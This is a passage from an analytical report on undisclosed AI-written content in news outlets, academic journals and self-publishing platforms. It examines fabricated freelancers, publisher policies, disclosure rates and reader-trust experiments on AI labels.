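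The Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news site, had a similar experience with an opinion column about the gig economy that it published on April 7, 2026. Kevin Edwards, its opinion editor, wrote on the site that the column hadn't seemed unusual. He grew suspicious only when the author sent an invoice under a different name. The social media links in the author's emails were dead, and the author's photograph was AI-generated. Edwards then found a batch of AI-generated columns from other invented authors among his recent submissions, and he pulled three columns he had planned to run.

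An invoice can show that an author is fake without showing that AI wrote the article, since dishonest writers were inventing people and quotations long before ChatGPT. AI is still the most likely explanation for Blanchard's articles, which covered subjects as different as Disneyland fans and journalism in Guatemala, but the evidence that her identity was false is much stronger than the evidence that she used AI. Wired didn't name the two detectors that failed to flag her article, so their failure is weak evidence about the best detectors now available.

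### People and places that don't exist

Most of Blanchard's other articles stayed online until August 2025. That month, she offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch, a report from Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where death investigators trained with human remains. Furedi couldn't find the town, which does not exist. Blanchard replied that it "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had pieced the story together partly from public records requests. When he asked to see the requests, she ignored the question.

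Furedi alerted Press Gazette, which found articles by Blanchard in at least six publications. Most of the articles quoted people the site couldn't trace, as Tobitt reported in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (2025). Business Insider took down two personal essays, one about working from home and one about having a first child at 45, within two and a half hours of Press Gazette's questions. SFGate, Index on Censorship and two smaller outlets also removed her work.

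Business Insider then searched its archive, and by September it had removed 38 essays in all. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* described the later deletions as quiet. Editor-in-chief Jamie Heller told staff that the concern was the authors' "identity or veracity", so the 38 essays were not necessarily all AI-written. According to Slashdot's *Wired Retracts Article By 'AI Freelancer'*, the Washington Post connected the supposed author of one of the removed essays to someone using Blanchard's name. The same person may therefore have used more than one byline.

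A Toronto editor exposed another freelancer by phoning and writing to the people in her articles. Nicholas Hune-Brown of The Local had accepted a pitch from Victoria Goldiee about private medicine, then began to doubt that she was in Toronto. A doctor she claimed to have interviewed said they had never spoken, and people she had quoted elsewhere told him the same. Tobitt reports that four publications removed articles by her. One was a personal essay in The Guardian about how people in Britain share music, which included the line "The future of our music is not written by algorithm." The people Hune-Brown contacted gave him evidence of fabrication, but his evidence that Goldiee had used AI was mostly her stock phrasing.

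Rival journalists also uncovered two older cases. In 2024 CJ Baker of the Powell Tribune in Wyoming noticed that quotations from the state's governor and a local prosecutor in the Cody Enterprise seemed slightly odd. He found that an Enterprise reporter was using AI to help write stories, and the paper's publisher and editor apologised, according to Fortune (2024). In 2023 the technology site Futurism found the photograph of a Sports Illustrated product reviewer on a website that sold AI-generated portraits.

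Sports Illustrated's publisher, Arena Group, removed the reviews and ended its contract with AdVon Commerce, the company that had supplied them. AdVon assured Arena that people had written and edited all the reviews, though Arena learned that some carried pen names. Two sources told Futurism that AI had generated some of the content. The reviewers were clearly invented, but the claim that AI wrote some of the text rests on those two sources.

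Sometimes the person misquoted is the first to notice. In February 2026 Ars Technica published an article that attributed several quotations to a software developer named Shambaugh. He had never written them and publicly suggested that AI had made them up, as Techdirt recounted. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had fabricated them. The site retracted the article within days and later fired the reporter.

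Shambaugh could be sure because he knew what was on his own blog, but someone who is quoted more often may not be. Vandermeersch, a journalist at the European publisher Mediahuis, apologised for publishing invented quotations. One of the people falsely quoted described in the Columbia Journalism Review a long search for remarks about "immersive knowledge" that had never been made.

### Wording that readers recognised

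In late March 2026 a reader told The New York Times that its January review of the novel *Watching Over Her* resembled one The Guardian had published the previous August. FlowingData (2026) quotes a comparison in which both reviewers describe a "lazy Machiavellian Stefano", with only a comma's difference, and call the book a love song to "a country of contradictions".

The reviewer, Alex Preston, admitted that he had used an AI tool on his draft and had failed to notice the Guardian material it added. The Times explained this in a note above the review, linked to the Guardian's review, and stopped working with him, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. He had written six reviews for the paper since 2021 and said he had not used AI on the others. Anyone can check the copied phrases, so the evidence is far stronger than a detector's result. But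 the reader had noticed the plagiarism rather than the AI use, and if the tool had improved Preston's sentences without borrowing any, the Times would probably never have known.

Style alone exposed a contributor to the Australian news site Crikey that month. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of an article about ethical influence by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political chief of staff. Tarnawsky told Crikey that she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes find better phrasing. The next day Crikey's editor, Sophie Black, announced that the site had taken the article down, and it also removed three earlier articles in the series. Crikey's opposition to AI was well known, and it had dismissed computer-generated articles as "unhuman slop" in its 2024 ban, as the University of Technology Sydney noted (UTS, 2024). But Black acknowledged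 that nobody had sent Tarnawsky the rules.

Around the end of May, The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age ran an opinion piece in which Cath Ellis, who oversees quality and integrity at Western Sydney University, urged students, "Don't outsource your thinking". Academics in a WhatsApp group suspected that AI had written it, one of them from the first paragraph. The Guardian checked it with Pangram, an AI detector, which also classified it as AI-written. Ellis readily explained that she had uploaded 40,000 words of her own material to Microsoft's Copilot and based her early drafts on its summaries, according to Information Age. Plagiarism Today's *When AI Policies Collide* (2026) adds that the university used AI to edit and proofread the piece.

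Ellis insisted that she had written the article "with" AI, and that AI had not written it. Her university called the method "sophisticated and appropriate". The Herald's editor, Jordan Baker, objected that neither Ellis nor the university had told the paper about the AI use. Ellis said she hadn't known the paper's policy, which allows AI for research and ideas but not for writing stories. She and Tarnawsky both described their AI use when asked, so an attestation like The Washington Post's might have prevented either case.

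The Times's "Modern Love" essay is harder to classify. In October 2025 the paper published Kate Gilgan's account of losing custody of her son while she was an alcoholic. Five months later another writer, Becky Tuch, accused her of using AI, citing only the essay's style, and other people posted detector results. Gilgan then confirmed that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity had helped her plan and edit the essay. She had asked a chatbot to gather everything online that might help her get into the column, and had repeatedly asked chatbots for feedback on drafts, such as whether she sounded histrionic. But she told Dupré in *We Talked to a Writer Accused of Publishing An AI-Generated Essay* that she had not pasted in any AI text, and compared the chatbots to an editor who rephrases a sentence or two.

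The accusers were right that AI played a large part in the essay, but nobody has shown that AI wrote it. When asked about the controversy, the Times said only that its journalism is "inherently a human endeavor". Harrison Dupré points out that the Times sent its strict May 2026 email to freelancers after both this dispute and the plagiarised review.

In the most recent case, anonymous readers who described themselves as academics sent a detailed analysis to The Martello Journal, a small online publication, on November 30, 2026. They alleged that one of its contributors had built a prize-winning career on AI-generated writing. They had not examined anything in the journal, but its editors did and became convinced that the contributor had sent them AI-generated work. The contributor denied it. In *We Got Hosed* (2026), the journal apologised to readers but withheld the contributor's name because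 its editors are not experts in detecting AI.

### Publishers that automated their own articles

When a publisher decides to use AI without making it plain, its editors already know, so outsiders or staff who object have to reveal it. In November 2022, CNET began an experiment that produced 77 short AI-drafted financial explainers, about 1% of what the site published in that period. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts. After outsiders found factual errors in one explainer, CNET checked them all and corrected 41. A few needed substantial changes, while others had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording.

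CNET's editors had let through faults in more than half of the AI-written articles. CNET did not audit comparable explainers written by people, so it is unclear how many of the faults came from using AI. Labels wouldn't have fixed the errors. In 2023, the newspaper chain Gannett published automated reports on high school sports under the byline "LedeAI" and still had to pause the experiment because of mistakes, Fortune reported.

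A more extreme case came in February 2026. Clickout Media, a search-marketing company, had bought three well-known gaming sites, The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider. Press Gazette reported that the company was believed to have fired up to 20 staff. The sites then filled with AI-written casino stories under the names of invented writers, with fake photographs and biographies. CNET's readers could at least complain to editors who cared about the site's reputation, but here the publisher itself had replaced the staff with fake writers.

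### How outlets responded

| Case | The article | What readers learned from the outlet | The writer or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET (2023) | Stayed up, with corrections where needed | That AI had been involved, in a clearer byline and disclosure | CNET paused the tool |
| Sports Illustrated (2023) | Removed | That a contractor had used pen names | Arena ended the contract |
| Wired (2025) | Removed | At first only that it fell below editorial standards; about three months later, the full story | Real identity unknown |
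| Business Insider (2025) | Removed | That the two Blanchard essays fell below its standards | Real identity unknown |
| New York Times book review (2026) | Stayed up, with a note | That an AI tool had added Guardian material | The Times stopped using him |
| Crikey (2026) | Removed, with three others | What the writer used ChatGPT for, and that Crikey hadn't sent her its rules | Named in the explanation |
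| Mississippi Free Press (2026) | Removed | How the invented author got past the editor | Removed from its system |
| Sydney Morning Herald (2026) | Removed | How other academics exposed the AI use | Named and interviewed |

The least helpful response is to delete an article and say only that it didn't meet the publication's standards. Readers can't tell from this whether the problem was libel, a factual mistake or invented people. Mashable and Fast Company had both followed up Wired's wedding story, and Wired's first note gave them no reason to think the couples weren't real. An outlet may hesitate to blame AI without proof, but it can still report what it has checked. A note saying "We could not confirm that the people in this article exist" would have warned readers without accusing anyone of using a chatbot.

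When the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland removed an article by Goldiee, its editor, Joshua King, told readers that the quotations were likely to be fabricated and contacted the people named in the article to apologise. The Guardian cited only "editorial standards reasons" in its notice on her music essay.

Deletion also seems too harsh for minor uses of AI. Tarnawsky had written for The Saturday Paper a month before the Crikey dispute. It kept her article and added a note that she had used ChatGPT in a limited way for research and as a thesaurus, which the publisher does not allow. Crikey removed four articles, although Black had identified no factual errors in them. The Sydney Morning Herald compromised by removing Ellis's piece from its opinion pages but reproducing it in its own report on the affair (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1512*, 2026), so readers could judge for themselves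 the "odd choices of words" that had revealed her use of AI.

Ending a contract punishes someone like Preston, who writes under his own name and has a reputation to protect, but it does little to an invented author, whose creator can submit work again with a new photograph. Another editor had already realized that the Mississippi columnist was fake before Edwards published the piece, but Edwards learned this only when he searched afterwards. Blanchard also took advantage of publications not sharing such information, sending editors links to her earlier bylines as proof that she was genuine. One editor who had turned her down told Press Gazette that he might have believed her if he had seen those bylines.

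### Who catches them, and when

Editors have caught many fakes before publication, usually by asking for something a fabricator can't supply. The Grind, a Toronto magazine, delayed its food issue in June 2025 after a writer admitted that the two restaurants they had described and the people they had quoted were "fictional composites". Its editors then strongly suspected AI in seven more commissioned articles, and some of the writers gave them fake phone numbers for sources. Sophia Epstein, a former magazine editor who also rejected Blanchard, began asking writers for identification from their interviewees.

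Another editor caught Blanchard by accident. In rejecting her pitch, the editor made up an example of the kind of source the magazine wanted, and Blanchard wrote back promising to interview that source.

All these checks depend on an article mentioning people and places. Furedi thought Blanchard could have published an op-ed without being caught, and the Mississippi column suggests Furedi was right, since Edwards had no reason to doubt it until the invoice came. When the writers were real people, no editor seems to have noticed anything before publication. A reader caught Preston, other academics caught Ellis and Tarnawsky, and another writer accused Gilgan.

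Detectors played a smaller part in these cases than public debate might suggest. The Guardian's Pangram result supported a suspicion that Ellis's colleagues already had, and Wired's two detectors gave the wrong result. Edwards considers detectors unreliable and plans to rely on training, tighter editing and local recruitment instead, but The Grind now uses a detector as part of its checks. Detectors are more useful for searching thousands of articles that nobody has reason to suspect, as Russell and colleagues did.

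### Why known cases are a biased sample

Russell and colleagues' audit flagged 17,059 newspaper articles from a single summer, while Tobitt had collected twelve entries over more than three years. The two figures measure different things, since many of the flagged articles broke no rule and one of Tobitt's entries can cover dozens of articles. But the gap is so large that the known cases must be a small part of all undisclosed AI use, and they are unlikely to be typical of it.

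Invented sources are the most obvious cause of bias in the known cases, because a false quotation gives someone a reason to complain. Suppose, as a made-up example, that newspapers publish 1,000 undisclosed AI-written articles and 50 of them contain an invented person or quotation. If half of those 50 come to light but only 1% of the other 950 do, the public will hear of about 35 cases. Around 70% of those will involve fabrication, compared with 5% of all the articles. We therefore can't use a list of scandals to estimate how often AI-written articles are false.

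Payment checks are just as selective. They catch people who use a false name and want money, so they will miss a chief executive who submits an op-ed for free under his own name. Complaints about style miss writers who edit out the phrases that readers associate with chatbots. Paul Linford, who edits the British trade site HoldtheFrontPage, told Index on Censorship that a fake newspaper his site exposed had been easy to identify "because the writing was so bad". He expects AI text to become harder to spot as it improves. The known cases may therefore make AI writing look clumsier than it usually is.

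Embarrassing cases are also more likely to become news. Ellis was telling students not to outsource their thinking, Ars Technica was covering a story about AI, and Index on Censorship had long warned about AI impersonating people before it published Blanchard. A similar lapse in a gardening column would attract far less attention. Large publications have more readers to notice a problem and more rivals to report it, yet Russell and colleagues found much higher rates of AI text at smaller papers.

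A less biased count would have to select articles regardless of complaints, then establish how each was written. Newspaper audits can do the first step with a detector, but establishing how the articles were written requires the writers' help.

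## What do academic journals and publishing platforms require?

Academic journals routinely ask authors whether AI helped with a text, which newspapers seldom ask their contributors. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined the January 2025 policies of 5,114 highly cited journals. They found that 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without requiring disclosure and 1,529 had no policy the researchers could find. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Journals are therefore a good place to study the effects of compulsory disclosure.

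Journals usually call the author's statement a declaration. It is an attestation if only the editors see it, and a disclosure to readers if the journal prints it.

### Why AI can't be an author

The journals' rule took shape within months of ChatGPT's release, when the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, issued a position statement. COPE (2023) said that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. A tool also has no legal standing, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Authors who use one must say in the paper which tool they used and how. They are responsible for the whole paper, including any parts the tool produced.

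The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says in *Use of AI by Authors* that authors should describe their AI use in both the cover letter and the paper. They should not list a chatbot as an author, and failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct "in some circumstances". The ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* also asks editors, publishers and reviewers to disclose which tools they use and for what purpose.

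In *Generative AI policies for journals*, the publisher Elsevier gives authors a declaration to complete. They name the AI tool and their reason for using it, and state that they reviewed the output and take "full responsibility for the content of the published article". Elsevier prints this declaration in the article.

In science, authorship largely means taking responsibility for the work, whereas in everyday speech an author is whoever wrote the words. A model therefore can't be an author of a paper even if it drafted every sentence, though a statistician who ran the analysis and checked the text can be one without having drafted any. Tofel's suggested newspaper byline, "By Susie Smith and Claude", would break all three sets of rules.

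The ban on AI authors is easy to follow, because an author only has to leave the AI off the author list. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review of rules relevant to orthopaedic research, calls the ban "largely symbolic". The review found that policies less often addressed fabricated references or errors that AI introduces into data, although these do more damage.

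### When language editing must be declared

Researchers who use a model to improve the English in a paper for an Elsevier journal must declare it if the model makes substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation, but not if it only does basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) repeated this distinction when Elsevier revised its policy in August.

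Neurosurgical Review, a Springer Nature journal, exempts "AI assisted copy editing" from disclosure, according to guidelines quoted in Retraction Watch's *As Springer Nature journal clears AI papers, one university’s retractions rise drastically* (2025). A surgeon might therefore have to declare AI copy editing at another journal but not at this one. If she wrote in Japanese and had a model translate the paper, Elsevier would require a declaration.

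Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, argues that the distinction between editing and checking grammar is unclear, and that journals don't explain how they will use authors' AI declarations. Authors may fear that editors will mark down a well-written paper that comes with a declaration, and that they will ask why someone who submitted an awkwardly written paper didn't get help.

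Elsevier asks authors to keep a record of their AI use, such as prompts, outputs and drafts with tracked changes, which editors may ask to see. These records could settle a dispute like Jonathan Alpert's, but few newspapers seem to ask for them in advance. The publishers' association STM announced in *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* that it is working with COPE and two international science bodies on a common standard.

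### How many authors declare AI use?

The clearest comparison of detected and declared AI use is *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, two staff members of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). They ran an AI detector on 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewers' comments from submissions to the AACR's ten journals between 2021 and 2024, including papers the journals later rejected.

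The detector flagged 0.22% of the abstracts submitted before October 2022, before ChatGPT was available. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts (2,749 of 11,959), 10% of methods sections and about 5% of reviewers' comments. At the earlier error rate, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts would be false positives.

The association required authors to disclose AI use when they submitted a paper, but fewer than 25% did, according to a Nature report excerpted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. The association then ran the detector on 7,177 manuscripts from the first half of 2025. It flagged 36% of the abstracts, while authors declared AI use in 9% of the submissions. Even if every declared manuscript was flagged, about three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts had no declaration.

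That doesn't mean three-quarters of those authors lied. The detector couldn't distinguish text a model composed from text it translated or edited, and authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI. Many of the authors elsewhere were probably polishing or translating their own work, and some may have thought of this as a grammar check. The comparison also misses AI text outside the abstract. Still, detector errors can't explain a gap this wide.

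The association's experience with reviewers suggests that bans have a limited effect too. After it prohibited AI in peer review in late 2023, the number of flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in one quarter, then began to rise again.

Other medical publishers have counted declarations without running a detector:

- Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, examined 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them. The monthly share rose from 1.6% to 4.2%.
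- AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, examined 25,114 research papers submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024. Authors declared AI use in 5.7% of them, and 87% of those authors had used it to improve their writing.

Both groups suspect underreporting. AlFayyad and colleagues point to surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research. The AACR's comparison is better evidence, because a researcher who used ChatGPT once to find an article would count in such a survey but have nothing to declare on most papers. The BMJ study team later suggested two explanations, deliberate omission and "uncertainty over what AI use needs to be disclosed" (reproduced by the blog Awesome Capital, 2026).

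### What published papers tell readers

Readers see even fewer declarations than these. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found disclosures of AI use for writing in 76 (0.1%). In the first quarter of 2025 the rate was 0.43%. They estimated that there was one paper with a disclosure for every 40 with statistical signs of AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* led with that estimate.

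The 0.1% is probably too low, because He and Bu counted only disclosures in the methods or acknowledgments and would have missed the separate section that Elsevier asks for. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), a study of engineering articles, counted statements anywhere outside the reference list. It found none from 2015 to 2022, one in 2023, then 1.1% of articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Most came from Elsevier journals, probably because Elsevier gives authors a heading and a sentence to fill in.

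He and Bu also found that AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without AI policies. They took this as evidence that the policies had failed, but nearly all the policies allow AI for writing, and authors who may use AI if they declare it have little reason to stop. A fairer test is whether the policies led authors to declare AI use, but there is little data on this. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that declared it appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% would have done so if policies had no effect and papers were spread evenly across the journals.

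Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use, while EMNLP let them disclose it in a checklist. Disclosure reached these rates even though neither conference strictly enforced its rule, so low disclosure is not inevitable. Computer scientists may feel less embarrassed about using tools that their own field built.

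Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure most necessary when AI had generated data, developed theories or proposed hypotheses, and rarely necessary when it had edited the text. But 96.5% of the ICLR disclosure statements mentioned editing, and 2.1% mentioned generating data. Authors may use AI for editing much more often, or they may mainly disclose uses that few people object to.

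Of the people surveyed, 71% expected authors to accept responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones did so. The same three-paragraph statement, which Pangram classified as AI-generated, appeared word for word in 95 unrelated ICLR papers. In it, the authors state that a model polished the language but had no part in the research design, and that they take full responsibility.

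A fill-in sentence seems to get more authors to declare AI use, but it also makes it easy to declare without thinking. JMIR Publications, which runs medical journals, instead asks authors a direct question. Since October 2026, authors have had to answer it when they submit and again when they resubmit, and JMIR publishes the answer with the article (JMIR, 2023).

Authors may also have a practical reason not to disclose AI use. Evanko and Di Natale found that manuscripts with text flagged as AI-written were much more likely to be rejected before peer review, wherever the authors worked. Editors may not have known about it, and the papers may have been weaker, so the result doesn't show that editors punished AI use. But an author who hears of the result could easily decide not to disclose.

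### Letters to the editor

Medical journals print letters that criticise recent papers, and usually don't send these letters to reviewers. A chatbot can write such a letter in seconds, and if it is published, it still counts as a publication on the writer's CV.

The malaria researcher Carlos Chaccour began studying such letters after receiving one about his New England Journal of Medicine paper on ivermectin, a drug that kills mosquitoes that bite treated people. The letter's writer complained that Chaccour had ignored an important study showing that mosquitoes become resistant to the drug. According to McGill University, Chaccour had written that study himself, and it did not show that. The letter also misdescribed another of his papers. Its writer, a physician who had published no letters before 2025, published 84 that year on 58 topics.

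In *Robot pen pals*, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues then analysed about 730,000 letters from the past two decades and identified a small group of writers whose combined output went from the bottom 5% in 2005–2022 to the top 5% in 2023–2025, largely at the expense of everyone else. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* reports a 376% rise in the number of authors who published ten or more letters in their first year of letter writing. *Pandora's Box* reports that 1,930 journals printed the group's letters, including 175 in The Lancet and 122 in the New England Journal of Medicine.

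This evidence covers the volume and timing of letters and doesn't establish how any one letter was written. Chaccour and colleagues say only that the growth "seems attributable" to generative AI. It is hard to think of another explanation for one person suddenly commenting on 58 medical topics, though a few of these writers may have done the work themselves.

Neurosurgical Review has taken the strongest known action against undisclosed AI text. The journal stopped accepting letters and commentaries in late 2024, after a flood of submissions that appeared to be AI-generated. It then retracted 129 papers between January 1 and February 10, 2025. Retraction Watch found that researchers at Saveetha University in India had written 87 of the retracted commentaries, including 35 by two people. According to the retraction notices, the articles had arrived within a short time and showed "strong indications"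 of AI text that the authors had not properly disclosed.

One of the two, Sivakamavalli Jeyachandran, objected that retraction is for fabricated data, plagiarism or harmful misinformation, and that failing to disclose AI use is a procedural oversight. But COPE's revised guidelines list undisclosed AI use among the forms of misrepresentation that justify retraction, according to Library Learning Space (2025). He has a stronger point about AI copy editing, which the journal doesn't require authors to declare, because the journal didn't explain in the notices how it ruled that out. The number of commentaries is more persuasive evidence than the wording of any one of them.

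COPE's advice is milder for a single suspect manuscript. At a forum summarised in The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025), it suggested that editors ask the authors about AI use, have them update their declaration, and avoid rejecting a paper on suspicion alone. The editor may still reject the paper if the authors can't resolve the editor's concerns.

### JAMA's ban on AI-drafted opinion

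Requiring disclosure doesn't solve the problem of volume. If the physician with 84 letters had attached an honest declaration to each, editors would still have had 84 letters to read, some with false accounts of other people's research.

The JAMA Network now prohibits some uses of AI rather than only requiring disclosure. Under guidance issued in August 2026, authors may not use AI to draft opinion articles, letters to the editor or online comments, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary that discloses AI assistance. Editors had seen a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from people with no expertise in the topic. Authors may still use AI to prepare a research paper if they disclose it, but not to generate the references. The network also reminded authors that they are responsible for the accuracy of everything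 they submit, whether AI or a person wrote it, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

Before the ban, the network's authors declared AI use more often for opinion than for research. Perlis and colleagues found that the odds of a declaration were 63% higher for letters, and 44% higher for Viewpoints, JAMA's opinion articles, than for original research.

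Treating opinion more strictly than research makes sense. A research paper has data and methods that other scientists can examine, no matter who wrote up the results. A letter offers little besides the writer's judgement, so if a model supplied that judgement, the journal has printed little of value. ICMJE and Elsevier have no separate rule for opinion in their general policies. JAMA's position is similar to The New York Times's position on guest essays, and it discourages honest declarations in the same way.

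### Publishing platforms

Anyone can publish on Medium, Substack or Amazon's Kindle store without an editor reading the text first. The companies that run them receive AI-written submissions just as letters editors do, but in much larger numbers. Their rules change often, and this section covers those announced by the end of 2024.

| Platform | Did writers have to declare AI text? | Did readers see it? | Effect on payment or reach |
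|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Kindle Direct Publishing | Yes, to Amazon, if AI generated the text | No | None announced |
| Medium | Yes, near the top of the story | Yes | No paywall earnings for AI-generated stories, and less distribution |
| Substack | No | Only if the writer chose to tell them | None specific to AI |
| LinkedIn | No, its AI labels covered images and video | No | None announced |
| Facebook | No, its AI labels covered images, video and audio | No | None announced |

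In September 2023, Amazon began asking authors whether their books were AI-generated. It counted a book as AI-generated if a tool had created the actual text, even if the author edited it heavily afterwards. Authors who wrote the text themselves and used AI to refine it didn't have to disclose that. This distinction is clearer than most newspapers' rules, but Amazon didn't show buyers the answers. That month it also limited authors to three new titles a day. The limit addressed the flood of AI-generated books more directly than the question did, because it applied to every author and didn't depend on truthful answers.

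In May 2024, Medium barred AI-generated stories from its Partner Program, which pays writers when subscribers read their work, even if the writer disclosed the AI use. Writers could still post such stories, but Medium showed the stories to few people beyond the writer's own followers. Writers therefore had a financial reason to hide that a story was AI-generated, since they lost the income only if they disclosed it or Medium noticed. By contrast, a journal author who declares AI editing can still be published, at least under the written rules.

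Substack told Wired in 2024 that it acted against spam and coordinated fake activity but did not remove posts merely because AI had produced them. LinkedIn and Facebook focused their AI labels on realistic pictures and recordings, which can make people believe an event took place. Someone could post an essay written entirely by AI on either network without breaking its disclosure rules, though the law might still require disclosure.

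Journals and platforms need these rules for different reasons. Scientists build on published papers for decades, so a journal needs to know who is responsible if a reference turns out to be invented, and when it retracts an article it leaves a public notice explaining why. A platform mostly needs to decide which of millions of texts to recommend and pay for. When Medium limits the reach of an AI-generated story, it does so regardless of whether the story is accurate.

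## Do readers trust a text less when they are told AI was used?

Most readers say publishers should disclose AI use, but in many experiments people trust a publisher or writer less after reading a disclosure. Researchers call this the transparency dilemma. A newspaper that labels its AI-written articles may lose trust that a less honest rival keeps, which gives both a reason to leave the label off. How much this matters depends on how much trust they lose and whether readers are right to react that way.

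### What readers say they want

Toff and Simon asked 1,483 Americans whether news organisations should alert readers when they use AI, and more than 80% said yes. Between 11% and 15% said they didn't need to know as long as the organisation stood by its reporting. Of those who wanted disclosure, 78% wanted a note explaining how the outlet had used AI, and half wanted a byline crediting AI. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports that 87% of Trusting News's respondents wanted to know why reporters had used AI, and 92% wanted proof that a person had checked the result. Demand for disclosure looks weaker when researchers ask about particular tasks, as the Reuters Institute did in 2024.

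Many people dislike AI-made news however openly a publisher labels it. *What the public wants* reported that in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by humans. The share comfortable with fully AI-made news was again 12% in the institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*. Meanwhile, the share who had used generative AI to get information in the past week rose from 24% to 38%. The comparison is rough because the 2026 report covers nine countries instead of six, but people don't seem to have become more comfortable with AI news as they used AI more.

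Readers have had little chance to learn what AI labels mean. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that about 24% of people across nine countries had seen one in the past week. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 6% of people in the UK saw AI labels daily, compared with 16% in the United States and about a third in Japan and Argentina. Only around 15% of people said they often or always suspected that an unlabelled story was partly or wholly AI-made, so most readers probably assume that an unlabelled article was written by a person.

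### The label and the source list

Toff and Simon tested the effect of a label with three articles that HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up, had generated. The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit and the criminal investigation of President Biden's son Hunter. Each participant read one article, credited to an invented outlet called "Intelligent Press". Some saw a label above it disclosing that AI had generated it, some saw a list of links to the news reports the software had drawn on, and others saw both or neither. The text of each article was the same for everyone, so any difference in the ratings came from the label or the list.

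Readers who saw the label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.9 among those who saw no label. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, about a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings. The label had no detectable effect on how accurate or fair readers found the article. The average accuracy rating on a four-point scale was 2.03 with the label and 2.06 without it.

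People trusted the outlet less even though they didn't find more faults in its article. Trust in an outlet also depends on what people expect from articles they haven't read yet. A reader can find no fault in a report on a council's vote to close a library and still expect more mistakes from a publisher that sends no reporter to the meeting.

The label reduced trust mainly when readers didn't get the list of sources. The list by itself made little difference to trust, which averaged 5.8 with it and 5.6 without it, a gap that could be due to chance. Toff and Simon suggest that the list reassured people that the article was in line with other coverage. They measured only ratings, so readers may have found the links reassuring without intending to open them. A newspaper couldn't do exactly the same for an article that a model wrote from a reporter's own notes, because there would be no earlier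 reports to list. It could link to sources such as council minutes and name the people the reporter interviewed, but Toff and Simon didn't test that.

The AI label lowered trust most among people who trusted the news most, and it made no difference to people who distrusted the news. The researchers had predicted that these distrustful people would welcome a machine as an alternative to biased journalists. Trust fell only among participants who knew more about how journalists gather and check news. A newspaper that adds labels may therefore lose trust among the people most likely to read it.

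The invented outlet limits what newspapers can learn from this experiment. Readers had no past experience of "Intelligent Press" to weigh against the label. The name may also have made them think of AI even without the label, since 19% of the readers who saw no label and left a comment brought up AI themselves. The gap between the groups might have been wider under a more ordinary name. The label also described more automation than most newspapers would have to disclose. Toff and Simon took its wording from HeyWire's description of its own fully autonomous software.

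### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Most labels are vaguer than HeyWire's description, and readers fill in the details themselves. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report two experiments on what readers assume, with 4,976 participants in the United States and the UK. Participants saw headlines that looked like Facebook posts and didn't name an outlet. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and each story had an original headline and one ChatGPT wrote from the article.

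In the first experiment, labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered people's ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it by 2.66 points on a scale converted to 100. Labelling a false headline "false" lowered them by 9.33 points, so people didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". But the AI label lowered these scores about as much for true headlines as for false ones, and it also lowered them for headlines written by people. The evidence is firmer for accuracy than for sharing, where the drop was too small to rule out chance.

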